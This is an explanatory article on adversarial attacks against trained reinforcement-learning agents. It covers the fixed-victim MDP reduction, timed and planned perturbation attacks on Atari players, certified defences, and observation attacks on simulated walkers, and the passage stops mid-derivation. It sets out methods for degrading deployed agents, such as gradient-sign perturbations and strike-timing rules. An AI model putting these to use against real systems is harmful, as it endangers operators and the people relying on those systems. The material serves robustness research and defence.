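# Training Adversarial Policies to Attack Trained Agents, and When an Attack Needs Several Steps

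## How a fixed victim turns an attack into a learning problem

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It repeatedly observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. Developers have used this method to build agents that play Atari games and Go and control simulated robots. An adversarial policy is another agent trained in the same way, except that its reward rises when one particular trained agent, the victim, does badly. The victim stays fixed while the attacker learns.

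Interest in such attackers grew out of research showing that imperceptibly small changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it. A classifier deals with one image at a time, but an agent acts repeatedly, and each action affects what it meets next. A disturbance that does no immediate harm may therefore lead the agent into a situation where a later disturbance makes it fail. Finding such combinations by hand is hard, but it becomes a standard learning problem if the victim's behaviour is assumed to stay fixed.

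### Policies, returns and Markov decision processes

One round of observing and acting is a step. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a game from the opening move to the result, or a robot's walk until it falls or time runs out. The agent's policy, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$; in most current agents it is a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode,

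$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $T(s'\mid s,a)$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, and a reward $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the current state and action settle the odds of what comes next, and earlier history adds nothing. Because of this, the best return anyone can expect from a state, $V^*(s)$, depends only on the reward available there and on the same quantity in the states that may follow:

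$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

Planning computes the solution to this equation from known $T$ and $R$, while reinforcement learning estimates it from experience when they are unknown. Every finite MDP has an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomness.

A two-player Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, models two agents acting in one environment. At each step both players act, the next state depends on both actions, and each player receives its own reward. In a zero-sum game, such as Go or a penalty shoot-out, one player's gain is the other's loss. The best policy in such a game depends on what the opponent does, so when both players keep learning, the best policy for each keeps changing.

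### The reduction

Let $\alpha$ be the attacker and $v$ the victim, whose policy $\pi_v$ no longer changes. In state $s$, the attacker picks an action $a_\alpha$, and the victim draws its own action $a_v$ with probability $\pi_v(a_v\mid s)$. The attacker does not control that draw, but the probabilities are the same every time the state recurs. Suppose a goalkeeper in a certain position dives left 70% of the time. For a kicker who shoots right, that 70% is a fixed part of the environment, like the friction of the grass.

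Averaging over the victim's possible actions therefore gives transition probabilities that depend on the attacker's action alone:

$$T_\alpha(s'\mid s,a_\alpha)=\sum_{a_v}\pi_v(a_v\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a_\alpha,a_v)$$

The same averaging gives the attacker's expected reward:

$$R'_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=\sum_{a_v}\pi_v(a_v\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_\alpha,a_v)\,R_\alpha(s,a_\alpha,a_v,s')$$

States, the attacker's actions, transition probabilities and rewards are all that an MDP needs. The victim has become part of the environment, and the attacker's objective is the ordinary one of maximising expected return:

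$$\max_{\pi_\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R'_\alpha\big(s_t,a_{\alpha,t}\big)\Big]$$

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) formulated the attack this way for simulated robot games in *Adversarial Policies*. They also explained that the attacker has to learn a policy because it cannot compute one directly. Even if the attacker knows all the rules of the game, $T_\alpha$ contains $\pi_v$, which it does not know. It can still play against the victim, record what happens and adjust, using any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

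Gleave and colleagues pointed out that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a manufacturer that sells robots or drones with fixed policies and updates them at intervals of months or even years. Between updates, one successful attack works against every customer. The assumption of a fixed victim fails if the victim keeps learning in use. $T_\alpha$ then drifts, and a policy trained against an earlier version of the victim may be useless against the current one.

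The argument also holds with more than two players. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to settings with many parties. If everyone outside the attacker's group follows a fixed policy, only the group's joint behaviour affects how the environment changes.

### Victims with memory and attackers with a partial view

The formulas above assume that the victim's action depends only on the current state, but many victims also have a memory. A common design is the LSTM, a network that carries a summary of past observations from step to step, so the victim can act differently on two visits to the same state. The attacker still has an MDP if the state is enlarged to include the content of the victim's memory, $m$, because the pair $(s,m)$ determines the probabilities of what comes next. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal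 Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for any victim with a finite memory. The new problem is larger, with a state for every combination of original state and memory content.

An attacker who cannot read that memory is missing part of the state. The problem is then a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the best action can depend on everything the attacker has seen so far. Such problems are in general much harder to solve. Ten of the eleven robot policies that Gleave and colleagues attacked were LSTMs. Their formula ignored the memory, but the attack still succeeded against several of them.

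Ma and colleagues studied attackers that see only part of the physical situation. They proved that fixing the victims still removes them as players, but the attacking side's learning problem is then partially observed. They tested this in a simulated chase where the victims were predators and the attacker controlled the prey. They trained a separate policy for each number of predators the prey might currently see, and shared experience between these policies because some cases came up too rarely to learn from alone. When random failures hid the predators from view, the attack cut the predators' performance to 52% of what they achieved against prey moving by a simple fixed rule. The attack remained effective even when the prey never saw a predator, partly because prey in this game are faster than predators and the trained prey mostly fled to the edge of the map at full speed, which requires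 little observation.

### A two-step attack, worked backwards

A small example shows what solving the attacker's MDP involves. An undisturbed victim earns a total reward of 10. It starts in state A, where the attacker can leave it alone, slow it down, or divert it to state B. Slowing the victim reduces its reward by 2 and has no later effect. Diverting it does not reduce its reward directly, but at B the attacker can disturb it again, which reduces its reward by 10. If the attacker leaves it alone at B, the victim recovers and still earns the full 10.

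Backward induction starts from the last decision. At B, disturbing the victim does 10 damage and leaving it alone does none, so B is worth 10 to the attacker. The attacker can then compare the options at A by adding the immediate damage from each to the most damage it can still do afterwards.

| State | Attacker's choice | Damage now | Most damage later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Disturb | 10 | 0 | 10 |
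| B | Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | Slow | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A | Divert to B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A | Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A one-step attack is chosen only for its immediate damage, so it slows the victim at A, and the victim loses 2 and never reaches B. Under the two-step attack, which diverts the victim and then disturbs it at B, the victim loses all 10. Neither step does any harm alone, because a diverted victim recovers if nothing happens at B, and an attacker waiting at B has nothing to disturb unless the victim has been diverted. A tester who tried each disturbance separately would record a worst loss of 2 and might call the victim fairly robust.

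A learning attacker does not have the table. If it starts by choosing at random, it diverts the victim one time in three and then disturbs it one time in two, so it finds the full combination in about one episode in six. From those episodes it learns first that B is valuable and then that diverting the victim is. Longer combinations are much harder to find by chance. If an attack needs five particular disturbances in a row and there are ten options each time, random play finds it once in 100,000 episodes, and until then the attacker has no evidence that a successful attack exists.

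The general condition follows from the two columns of damage. Let $d(s,a)$ be the expected immediate damage of disturbance $a$ in state $s$, and let

$$Q(s,a)=d(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T_\alpha(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')$$

be its long-run damage, assuming that the attacker continues as well as possible. One-step attacks suffice when, at every state they lead to, the disturbance with the greatest immediate damage also has the greatest long-run damage. A shortfall at any state the attack actually reaches makes the whole attack weaker than the best one. The condition holds automatically if disturbances do not affect where the victim goes next, because the second term is then the same for every choice. It also holds in the example when the attacker discounts heavily: with $\gamma$ below 0.2, ten points later are worth less than two now.

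*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) examines four common rules for choosing perturbations, which are bounded changes to what the victim observes: make the victim's best action less likely, make its worst action more likely, steer it toward actions with low estimated value, or push its behaviour as far as possible from normal. For each rule, the paper constructs a small MDP and a victim against which the rule can fail to produce the strongest attack. The rule based on estimated value takes the future into account but can still miss the combination, because it uses the victim's own estimates, which assume that nobody will interfere again. In the example above, those estimates put the value of B at 10 because an undisturbed victim recovers there, so the rule gives no reason for the diversion. These constructions prove that a gap between such rules and the strongest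 attack can exist, but they do not show how large it is for a given Atari player or robot.

The gap also appears in victims that don't use neural networks. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used a small grid in which the attacker could shift the victim's observed position by one cell. The victim followed an optimal policy stored as a table, and it always reached its goal when it wasn't attacked. An attacker trained on the corresponding MDP repeatedly sent it into a trap.

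### Three meanings of "multi-step"

A multi-step attack chooses its disturbances together, so that early ones set up the damage done by later ones. People can easily confuse this with three other properties, but an attack can have any of them without planning its disturbances together.

An attacker can repeat a one-step attack many times within an episode. For example, it might add noise to every frame of a video game, choosing the noise each time only for its effect on the victim's next move.

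An attacker may also act only once and cause harm that appears many steps later. For example, a shove might turn a robot slightly off course, so that it walks into a ditch a minute later. The attacker has to look ahead to choose that shove, and a one-step attack might well miss it, but the shove doesn't set up any later disturbance.

Finally, an attacker may improve over many training episodes even if the attack it learns takes only one step. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, trained an attacker to make GPT-2, a small early language model, produce toxic text by altering the model's internal activity. Training ran for 150,000 steps, and every episode was one step long.

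### Two routes of attack and three kinds of access

An attacker can alter the victim's observations. The attack leaves the true state unchanged, but the victim acts on a false reading of it. Usually a limit $\varepsilon$ keeps each perturbation small, and the attacker receives the negative of the victim's reward. This objective has been stable for years, and *CIVA* (2026) still describes a learned attacker as one that minimises the victim's summed reward while keeping every perturbation within such a limit. Fixing the victim yields an MDP here too, in which the attacker's "action" is the observation it passes to the victim.

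The attacker can instead act in an environment it shares with the victim, as an opponent, a pedestrian or another driver. Gleave and colleagues argued that this is often the more realistic threat. A pedestrian can change what a car's camera records only by moving in front of it, and cannot rewrite pixels or make a building disappear.

The two routes lead to the same kind of problem for an attacker, but to different kinds for a defender. When the attacker is fixed and the victim learns, the victim faces an MDP if the attacker is an opponent in a shared environment, by the same argument as before with the roles exchanged. If the attacker instead alters the victim's observations, the victim faces a POMDP because it never sees the true state, as Zhang and colleagues showed. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) describes this imbalance as a one-sided game in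 which the attacker sees everything and the defender sees only the altered observations.

What an attacker can learn also depends on its access to the victim. With black-box access, it sees only the victim's actions. With grey-box access, it can also run the victim's network on inputs it chooses, as can anyone who downloads or buys a program and runs a copy. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) assumes grey-box access. With white-box access, the attacker can also read the weights, so it can inspect the network's internal activity or calculate which small change to an input would shift the output most. Researchers use these terms differently. Zhang and colleagues call their attack black-box because it doesn't need this calculation, although it does feed the victim observations the attacker has made.

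Better access to the victim mostly helps an attacker learn faster. Casper and colleagues trained attackers against 20 victims in a simulated football game, giving some of them the victim's internal activity as an extra input. The best of these did as well after 5 million steps as the black-box attacker did after 50 million, and went on to do better. Casper and colleagues saw the method as an advantage for defenders who test before release, since developers can always inspect the internals of their own agents and outsiders often cannot.

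With enough computation, an attacker could become a stronger player than the victim, and its wins would reveal no particular flaw. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* therefore measures the attacker's training and running time alongside its win rate, to rule out the trivial attack of training the same program for longer.

### Exploitability and what an attack can establish

The policy that does as well as possible against one fixed opponent is the best response to it. In a two-player zero-sum game, let $v^*$ be the result the victim's side would get if both sides played perfectly, and let $v(\pi_v,\pi_\alpha)$ be the victim's expected result against a given attacker. The victim's exploitability is the amount it loses, compared with perfect play, when it meets its best response:

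$$\delta(\pi_v)=v^*-\min_{\pi_\alpha}v(\pi_v,\pi_\alpha)$$

The attacker's MDP and this definition describe the same object, since an optimal policy in that MDP is the best response. An attacker that someone has actually trained can be no better than the best response, so for any trained $\pi_\alpha$

$$\delta(\pi_v)\;\ge\;v^*-v(\pi_v,\pi_\alpha)$$

A successful attack thus gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, since another attack might beat it more often. The bound is subject to sampling error because the win rate is measured over a finite number of games.

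Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the asymmetry. Suppose a player shows rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. Perfect play by both sides averages 0. The best response to this player is always paper, which beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, for an average gain of 0.25, the player's exploitability. If the attacker's training goes badly and it settles on always showing rock, it averages 0. The resulting bound is that exploitability is at least 0, which is true of any player.

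Failed attacks on real agents are uninformative for the same reason. The training may have been too short, the settings wrong, or the useful combination too rare to find by chance. When Sun and colleagues attacked simulated robots, they trained 50 attackers with different settings and reported the strongest, which suggests that a single run is unreliable. In poker, we can measure directly how far an attacker falls short, because the exact exploitability of some very simple strategies is known. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an attacker against a player that always calls, and the attacker won only 69% of what the best response would have won.

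Exploitability has a weakness as a measure in win-or-lose games. Timbers and colleagues compared a program that always resigns with a strong chess program that one clever line of play can defeat. Both are maximally exploitable, even though they aren't equally good. They suggested also measuring how much training it takes to find the winning line.

Strictly speaking, exploitability is defined for games. When an attacker alters the victim's observations, the corresponding measure is the victim's worst possible return under a given limit $\varepsilon$ on the alterations. As in games, the worst case is at least as bad as what a trained attacker achieves.

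### Planning an attack and planning a defence

A failed attack is conclusive only if the attacker has solved its MDP exactly. McMahan and colleagues studied how hard it is to find an exact solution. They divided each step into four moments: the environment enters a state, the victim receives an observation, the environment receives the victim's action, and the victim receives a reward. At each moment, the attacker may replace the corresponding state, observation, action or reward with another from a permitted set. Treating the four moments as separate steps gives a larger MDP, whose number of states grows at most as the product of the numbers of original states, observations, actions and reward values.

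Planning methods solve an MDP in polynomial time, which means the computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They can therefore compute an optimal attack in polynomial time too. This result assumes a finite problem with every state listed and a fixed victim policy that the attacker knows. It also requires that rewards take finitely many values or that the attacker does not change them. For an attacker who does not know the environment or the victim, McMahan and colleagues proved that the amount of experience needed to learn an attack is also polynomial.

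Defence means choosing a policy that does as well as possible against the worst attack it will meet. McMahan and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard when the attacker can alter observations, even if the victim accepts an approximately optimal policy and even if both sides use only memoryless policies. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of scheduling, routing and logic problems for which nobody has found a polynomial-time method. Their proof starts with any POMDP and allows the attacker only to replace the true state with what the POMDP would have shown. Defending against this single, fully known attack is the same task as solving the POMDP, which was already known to be NP-hard.

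Defence is harder than attack here because the attacker can alter the victim's observations. If the victim sees the true state and the attacker can tamper only with states, actions and (finitely many) rewards, an optimal defence against a purely hostile attacker can also be computed in polynomial time. For tasks of fixed length, this is true even if the attacker isn't purely hostile.

McMahan and colleagues illustrated both attack and defense on a ten-by-ten grid with pools of lava, where the attacker could act only in two unmonitored corners. An undisturbed victim scored 3. The best attack on its observations lured it into the lava and lowered its score to −100, while the best attack on its actions lowered it to −160. A victim that planned for the attack passed between the two corners and still scored 3.

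Solving the attacker's problem exactly takes time polynomial in the number of states. That is manageable for a grid with a hundred cells but not for Go, where Timbers and colleagues put the number of decision points at about $10^{170}$. In video games, an attacker who alters observations has to choose a whole image at every step, and Sun and colleagues found that learning to do so directly becomes intractable. Against agents of this scale, attackers have to approximate the best attack, so their results give only a lower bound on the damage it could do.

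## Timed and planned attacks on Atari players

The first attacks on game-playing networks applied a method from image classification to each frame of a video game separately, without trying to approximate the best attack over a whole episode. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tested this method on agents for the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The agents saw the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with each pixel's brightness given as a number between 0 and 1. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more.

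### One perturbation per frame

The changes came from the fast gradient sign method. For example, if a network's output is a weighted sum of its input pixels, $w^\top x$, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, the attacker raises the output most by adding $\varepsilon$ where the weight is positive and subtracting $\varepsilon$ where it is negative. Each change is tiny, but a frame has 7,056 pixels and all the changes push the output in the same direction, so their combined effect can be large.

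A real network is not a weighted sum, but for small changes around a given image it behaves roughly like one. The attacker defines a loss $J(\theta,x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for the image and $y$ for the network's output, a probability for each action. The loss is low when the network puts nearly all its probability on the action it already prefers. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels then plays the part of $w$, and the perturbation is

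$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Adding $\eta$ makes the victim less sure of its preferred action and often makes it switch to another. The formula doesn't account for which action the victim switches to or what happens afterwards, so this is a one-step attack repeated on every frame.

A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so an altered frame saved in that format rounds back to the original. The attacker therefore has to change the network's input directly, not the picture on the screen. When the changes didn't have to be invisible, altering a few pixels by a lot did even more damage. In one Pong example, the best perturbation of this kind added a fake ball below the real one.

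Computing the gradient requires white-box access, but Huang and colleagues also tested perturbations computed on a different network trained for the same game. These also lowered the victim's score, but by less, and the effect was weaker still when the other network was trained with a different algorithm. An attacker with a copy of the game can therefore train its own player and compute perturbations on that, provided it can tamper with what the victim sees.

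### Striking when the victim has most to lose

Attacking every frame wastes most of the effort. In Pong, a wrong move matters when the ball is about to reach the paddle and hardly matters when the ball is at the other end. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, tested this on a single Pong player with the same limit of 0.001 per pixel. Perturbing every tenth frame did little. They then perturbed a frame only when the victim's value function, its estimate of future reward, was above a threshold. This did far more damage with about 120 perturbations per episode, compared with 125 when perturbing every tenth frame.

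Another of their tests narrows down why the blind schedule failed. When they computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the nine frames in between, the attack worked as well as one that computed a new perturbation for every frame. Old perturbations still fooled the victim, so the blind schedule failed because it left the right frames unperturbed.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treated timing as a problem in its own right. For each of the $L$ steps in an episode, the attacker decides whether to strike and with what perturbation, subject to a limit on the number of strikes. There are $2^L$ possible schedules, more than $10^{30}$ for an episode of 100 steps, and every strike changes the frames that follow. Lin and colleagues replaced this search with a simple rule, which they called the strategically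 timed attack. It measures how much more likely the victim is to take its favourite action than its least favourite:

$$c(s_t)=\max_a\pi(a\mid s_t)-\min_a\pi(a\mid s_t)$$

The attacker strikes when $c(s_t)\ge\beta$, so a higher threshold $\beta$ means fewer strikes. Suppose a Pong player facing an approaching ball gives probability 0.90 to moving up, 0.06 to staying put and 0.04 to moving down. Then $c$ is $0.90-0.04=0.86$. When the ball is far away and each probability is near a third, $c$ is close to 0, and the attacker doesn't strike at any sensible threshold. Agents trained with an algorithm called DQN estimate a value for each action instead of a probability, so the attacker first converts the values into probabilities with a standard formula.

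After picking a frame, the attacker searches for a small perturbation that makes the victim take its lowest-ranked action. Lin and colleagues used an optimisation method by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner for this, which is slower than the gradient sign method but had already beaten several defences. They attacked players of Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking every step.

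Although its timing is good, the timed attack is still a one-step attack. Like other rules based on the victim's own estimates, it gives no extra weight to a step that only prepares for a later attack.

### Luring the victim to a chosen state

In Lin and colleagues' enchanting attack, the attacker picks a target state, in practice a frame of the game, and plans how to bring the victim there in $H$ steps. It first plans as though it could choose the victim's actions directly. A video-prediction network, trained on recordings of the game, predicts the frame that would follow from any given sequence of actions. The attacker samples 2,000 sequences, ranks them by how close their predicted final frames are to the target, keeps the best 400 and samples again near them. After several rounds, it takes the best sequence and computes a perturbation meant to make the victim choose the first action in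 that sequence. The attacker then plans again from the real next frame, so one failed perturbation does not ruin the attack.

To test this, Lin and colleagues saved a game at ten points, played $H$ random actions from each and recorded the frame they reached. They then restored each save and tried to lure the victim to the recorded frame. For targets less than 40 steps ahead, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games.

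Prediction error limits planned attacks because each prediction builds on the ones before it, so a small mistake about the ball's direction grows. If each predicted step were right 99% of the time, a prediction 40 steps ahead would be right about 67% of the time, and one 120 steps ahead about 30%. Planning again after each real frame helps, but the attacker still lacks any information that the frame doesn't contain. The two games with lower success rates, Seaquest and Chopper Command, both have several enemies that behave randomly, and Lin and colleagues attributed the poorer predictions to these enemies. Their test also compares whole frames, so an attack could count as a failure when the victim was in the right place but the enemies were not.

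Because the targets were random, the 70% figure measures how well an attacker can steer a victim but gives little indication of how far it can reduce the victim's reward. A harmful state might be harder to reach than a random one, particularly if a well-trained victim has learned to avoid it.

### One or two well-chosen steps

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined planning with very few strikes. Their critical-point attack looks only a few steps ahead. At each step $t$, the attacker first predicts the state $s_{t+M}$ that the victim will reach after $M$ steps if nobody interferes. It then goes through every sequence of $N$ forced actions, lets the victim behave normally for the remaining steps, and predicts the resulting state $s'_{t+M}$. It strikes if

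$$\big|T(s'_{t+M})-T(s_{t+M})\big|>\Delta$$

where $T$ measures danger and $\Delta$ is a threshold. The attacker has to write $T$ by hand for each task. For TORCS, a driving simulator, it was the car's distance from the middle of the road. For Pong and Breakout, it was the distance between ball and paddle, multiplied by the probability that the ball was about to get past. Sun, Zhang and colleagues had tried using predicted reward instead, but it became inaccurate as they looked further ahead.

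They also had their Atari model predict the contents of the console's memory, a short list of numbers that describes the game, instead of images. They trained their prediction models on about 20 million frames. Predicting memory makes forecasting much easier than in the enchanting attack, but the attacker needs access to the game's internals and enough knowledge of the game to define what counts as danger.

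Their antagonist attack needs no such knowledge. It is an adversarial policy that learns to choose, at each step, whether to strike and which action to try to force, and it can strike only a fixed number of times. Carlini and Wagner's method computes the perturbation, whereas later attackers learned to alter the observations directly.

The table shows how many steps each method had to attack to make the victim fail or lose much of its reward. The last four tasks involve simulated robots.

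| Task | Critical-point attack | Antagonist attack | Timed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Breakout | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| TORCS | 1 | not reported | about 80 |
| Inverted pendulum | not reported | 2 | not applicable |
| Hopper | not reported | 1 | not applicable |
| Half-cheetah | not reported | 5 | not applicable |
| Walker | not reported | 3 | not applicable |

Pong and Breakout are the clearest cases here of an attack that needs several steps. One forced move was not enough to make the paddle miss the ball, but two in a row were. In TORCS, a single wrong turn of the wheel could cause a crash, though the effect usually took a couple of steps to show. The attack therefore had to look ahead, but it did not need to combine several forced moves.

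TORCS also shows a weakness of the timed attack, which tended to strike while the car was on a straight. The victim earns most reward there and so has strong preferences among actions, but it also has room to recover. The critical-point attack struck at the corner. The gap between 1 step and 80 is not quite a fair measure of this difference, because the timed attack needs a finite list of actions, so Sun, Zhang and colleagues had to train a second driver for it, with seven steering positions instead of continuous steering.

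The Atari step counts don't cover full games. The antagonist's three steps are for one life, and the timed attack's six steps in Pong made up 9% of the steps, which implies a stretch of fewer than 70. More importantly, the attackers could force any action they liked at a chosen step, because the method for computing perturbations worked on every input. Even a skilled player would fail if forced into the wrong action at a critical moment, so the counts reflect how few wrong actions it takes to fail each task as much as how fragile each network is.

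The critical-point attack thoroughly searches a small set of action sequences. With six joystick actions, there are 36 possible sequences of two actions, which are easy to search, but about 60 million sequences of ten. The attack also considers only consecutive strikes, so it would miss a combination of strikes that are far apart in time. The antagonist can space out its strikes, but it must learn which spacing works by trial and error.

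### A guarantee against an attacker who adapts

All these attacks put a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do. A guarantee puts an upper bound on it by proving that no attack of a given size can push the return below some figure. Earlier guarantees for reinforcement learning dealt with one frame at a time and proved that the victim's action would stay the same under any small perturbation. The return cannot change if that holds for every frame, but if it fails for a single frame, the proof gives no useful bound on the return, even if the ball is far away in that frame and the action does not matter.

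Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) proved a bound on the total reward directly in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Their defence adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before the victim's network receives it. The idea comes from image classification. Adding enough noise to an original image and an altered one makes the two sets of possible noisy images overlap heavily. The classifier often gets the same input either way, so its answers cannot differ much.

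The classification proof assumes that the perturbation does not depend on the noise, but in an episode it can. Suppose the noise on the first frame makes the paddle move up. The attacker sees the move, learns something about the noise, and chooses a different second perturbation than it would have if the paddle had moved down. The proof requires the noisy observations over both frames to follow the original bell-shaped distribution, shifted by a fixed amount. Here they do not, because the shift on the second frame depends on the noise on the first.

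Kumar and colleagues repaired the proof for an attacker with a total budget $B$ for the episode,

$$\sqrt{\sum_t\lVert\epsilon_t\rVert^2}\le B$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$. The attacker can spend this unevenly. Striking a quarter of the frames costs half as much as striking all of them at the same strength.

They first showed that an attacker gains nothing by acting randomly, since some fixed rule for reacting to events does at least as much harm. They then worked backwards from the end of the episode. Given the earlier events, the remaining noise is distributed the same way in every direction, so in the worst case only the combined size of the remaining perturbations matters. They could therefore merge the last two perturbations into one at the earlier frame without changing the worst case. Repeating this moves the whole budget to the first frame, where the attacker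 has no past noise to react to, so the classification argument applies again.

If the smoothed victim reaches some goal with probability at least $p$ when nobody attacks, then under any attack within the budget it still reaches the goal with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A victim that wins 95% of its rallies is sure to win at least 74% when $B$ equals $\sigma$, and at least 36% when $B$ is twice $\sigma$. For games with a running score, Kumar and colleagues applied the bound to the chance of passing each possible score and added up the results, which gives a guaranteed expected return. Nobody can improve the formula without assuming more about the game, because they also constructed a one-step game in which an attacker achieves exactly this much damage.

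The guarantee is useful in short games. In a version of Pong that ends after the first goal, usually about 100 steps, the smoothed player's guaranteed win rate against any attack within the budget was higher than an undefended player's actual win rate against a timed attack, which saved its budget for frames where a wrong action would do enough harm. The same was true in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart.

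For a full game of Pong, to 21 points, the guarantee was too weak to be useful. The proof has to cover games where one early disturbance can spoil all later rewards, but a lost rally in Pong has little effect on the next one. To spoil every rally, an attacker needs a total budget that grows with the square root of the number of rallies, while the amount of noise the player can tolerate stays the same. Kumar and colleagues also attacked their smoothed players and did much less damage than the guarantee allows. They could not tell whether the guarantee was too pessimistic or their attack too weak. The true worst case lies somewhere between the damage they measured and the limit the guarantee sets.

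### Timing in recent benchmarks

The distinctions from 2017 are still in use. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes three kinds of attack: those that run all the time, those that run only at selected moments, and those that aim at a particular target. Benchmarks have been slower to include the last two. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) built a public library for comparing attacks and defences and ran 192 combinations over 115,200 episodes of a lunar-landing task and a motorway-driving task. The library's three attacks all compute a perturbation for each step separately.

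On the landing task, the worst of these attacks reduced one undefended agent to 59% of its normal performance, averaged over several perturbation sizes. Averaging each observation with the two before it raised that to 75%. Two other defences, which clip or replace suspicious observations, did more harm than the attacks. The attacks barely affected the motorway agents, one of which scored exactly 100% under every attack and defence. That agent may be robust, or it may drive the same way whatever it observes. The benchmark contains no timed or planned attacks, so a high score doesn't rule out that a few well-chosen perturbations would cause a crash.

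Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, varied the timing of attacks on four agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. Across 20 simulated control tasks, they perturbed every frame, every $n$th frame, or only the frames in the first or second half of an episode. Early and frequent perturbations did the most harm. These agents carry a memory from step to step, so an early false observation can keep distorting later decisions. The schedules were fixed in advance, like the blind schedule that had so little effect in Kos and Song's Pong test, so the results probably understate the harm that the same number of well-timed perturbations could do. The steps in this benchmark's "multi-step" attacks are ten rounds of calculation that refine the perturbation of a single frame, not steps in the episode.

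*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares these attacks directly. Its DQN player scored 356 in Breakout without an attack, 58 under Lin and colleagues' timed attack and 34 under the gradient sign method applied to every frame. The paper's own attack, which accounts for earlier perturbations when computing the next one, lowered the score to 7. He and colleagues attribute the timed attack's weaker result to the difficulty of locating the critical frames. However, when the attackers had to compute their perturbations on a substitute network, the timed attack lowered the score to 68, while the every-frame attack lowered it only to 118. The paper's own attack was still the strongest, with a score of 28.

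## Learned attacks on the sensors of simulated walkers

An Atari frame has thousands of pixels, so most attackers use the victim's network to compute a perturbation for each frame separately. The simulated robots in this section have between 11 and 111 sensor readings, few enough that an attacker can use reinforcement learning to choose which false readings to send, and so plan its attack over a whole episode.

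### The bodies and the permitted error

Most of this research uses four bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. At each step the agent receives a list of readings, such as joint angles and speeds, and sends a command to each joint. The reward is mostly for moving forward. A good agent earns several thousand points in an episode, one that stands still earns very little, and one that runs backwards can score below zero.

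| Body | Shape | Sensor readings | Joint commands | Usual limit $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg | 11 | 3 | 0.075 |
| Walker2d | two legs | 17 | 6 | 0.05 |
| HalfCheetah | flat two-legged runner | 17 | 6 | 0.15 |
| Ant | four legs | 111 | 8 | 0.15 |

The limits apply to readings after the software has subtracted each one's average and divided by its standard deviation. A limit of 0.15 therefore lets the attacker shift every reading, at every step, by up to 15% of its standard deviation. Researchers have kept these limits for years, and *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library for comparing defences, still uses them for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

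The limit on error size makes more sense as a model of faulty or noisy sensors than of a break-in, because someone who had broken into a robot's sensors would have no reason to keep the errors small. On this reading, the attacker finds the most harmful errors that sensors of a given accuracy could produce.

### A decision process with false readings

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, named this problem the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. It adds to an ordinary MDP a set $B(s)$ of the readings that the attacker may show the victim when the true state is $s$. For the walkers, $B(s)$ contains every list of readings in which no number differs from its true value by more than $\varepsilon$. The victim acts on the false reading $\hat s$, but the attack does not change the true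 state.

For a fixed victim $\pi$, the lowest return that any attacker can force from state $s$ satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big]$$

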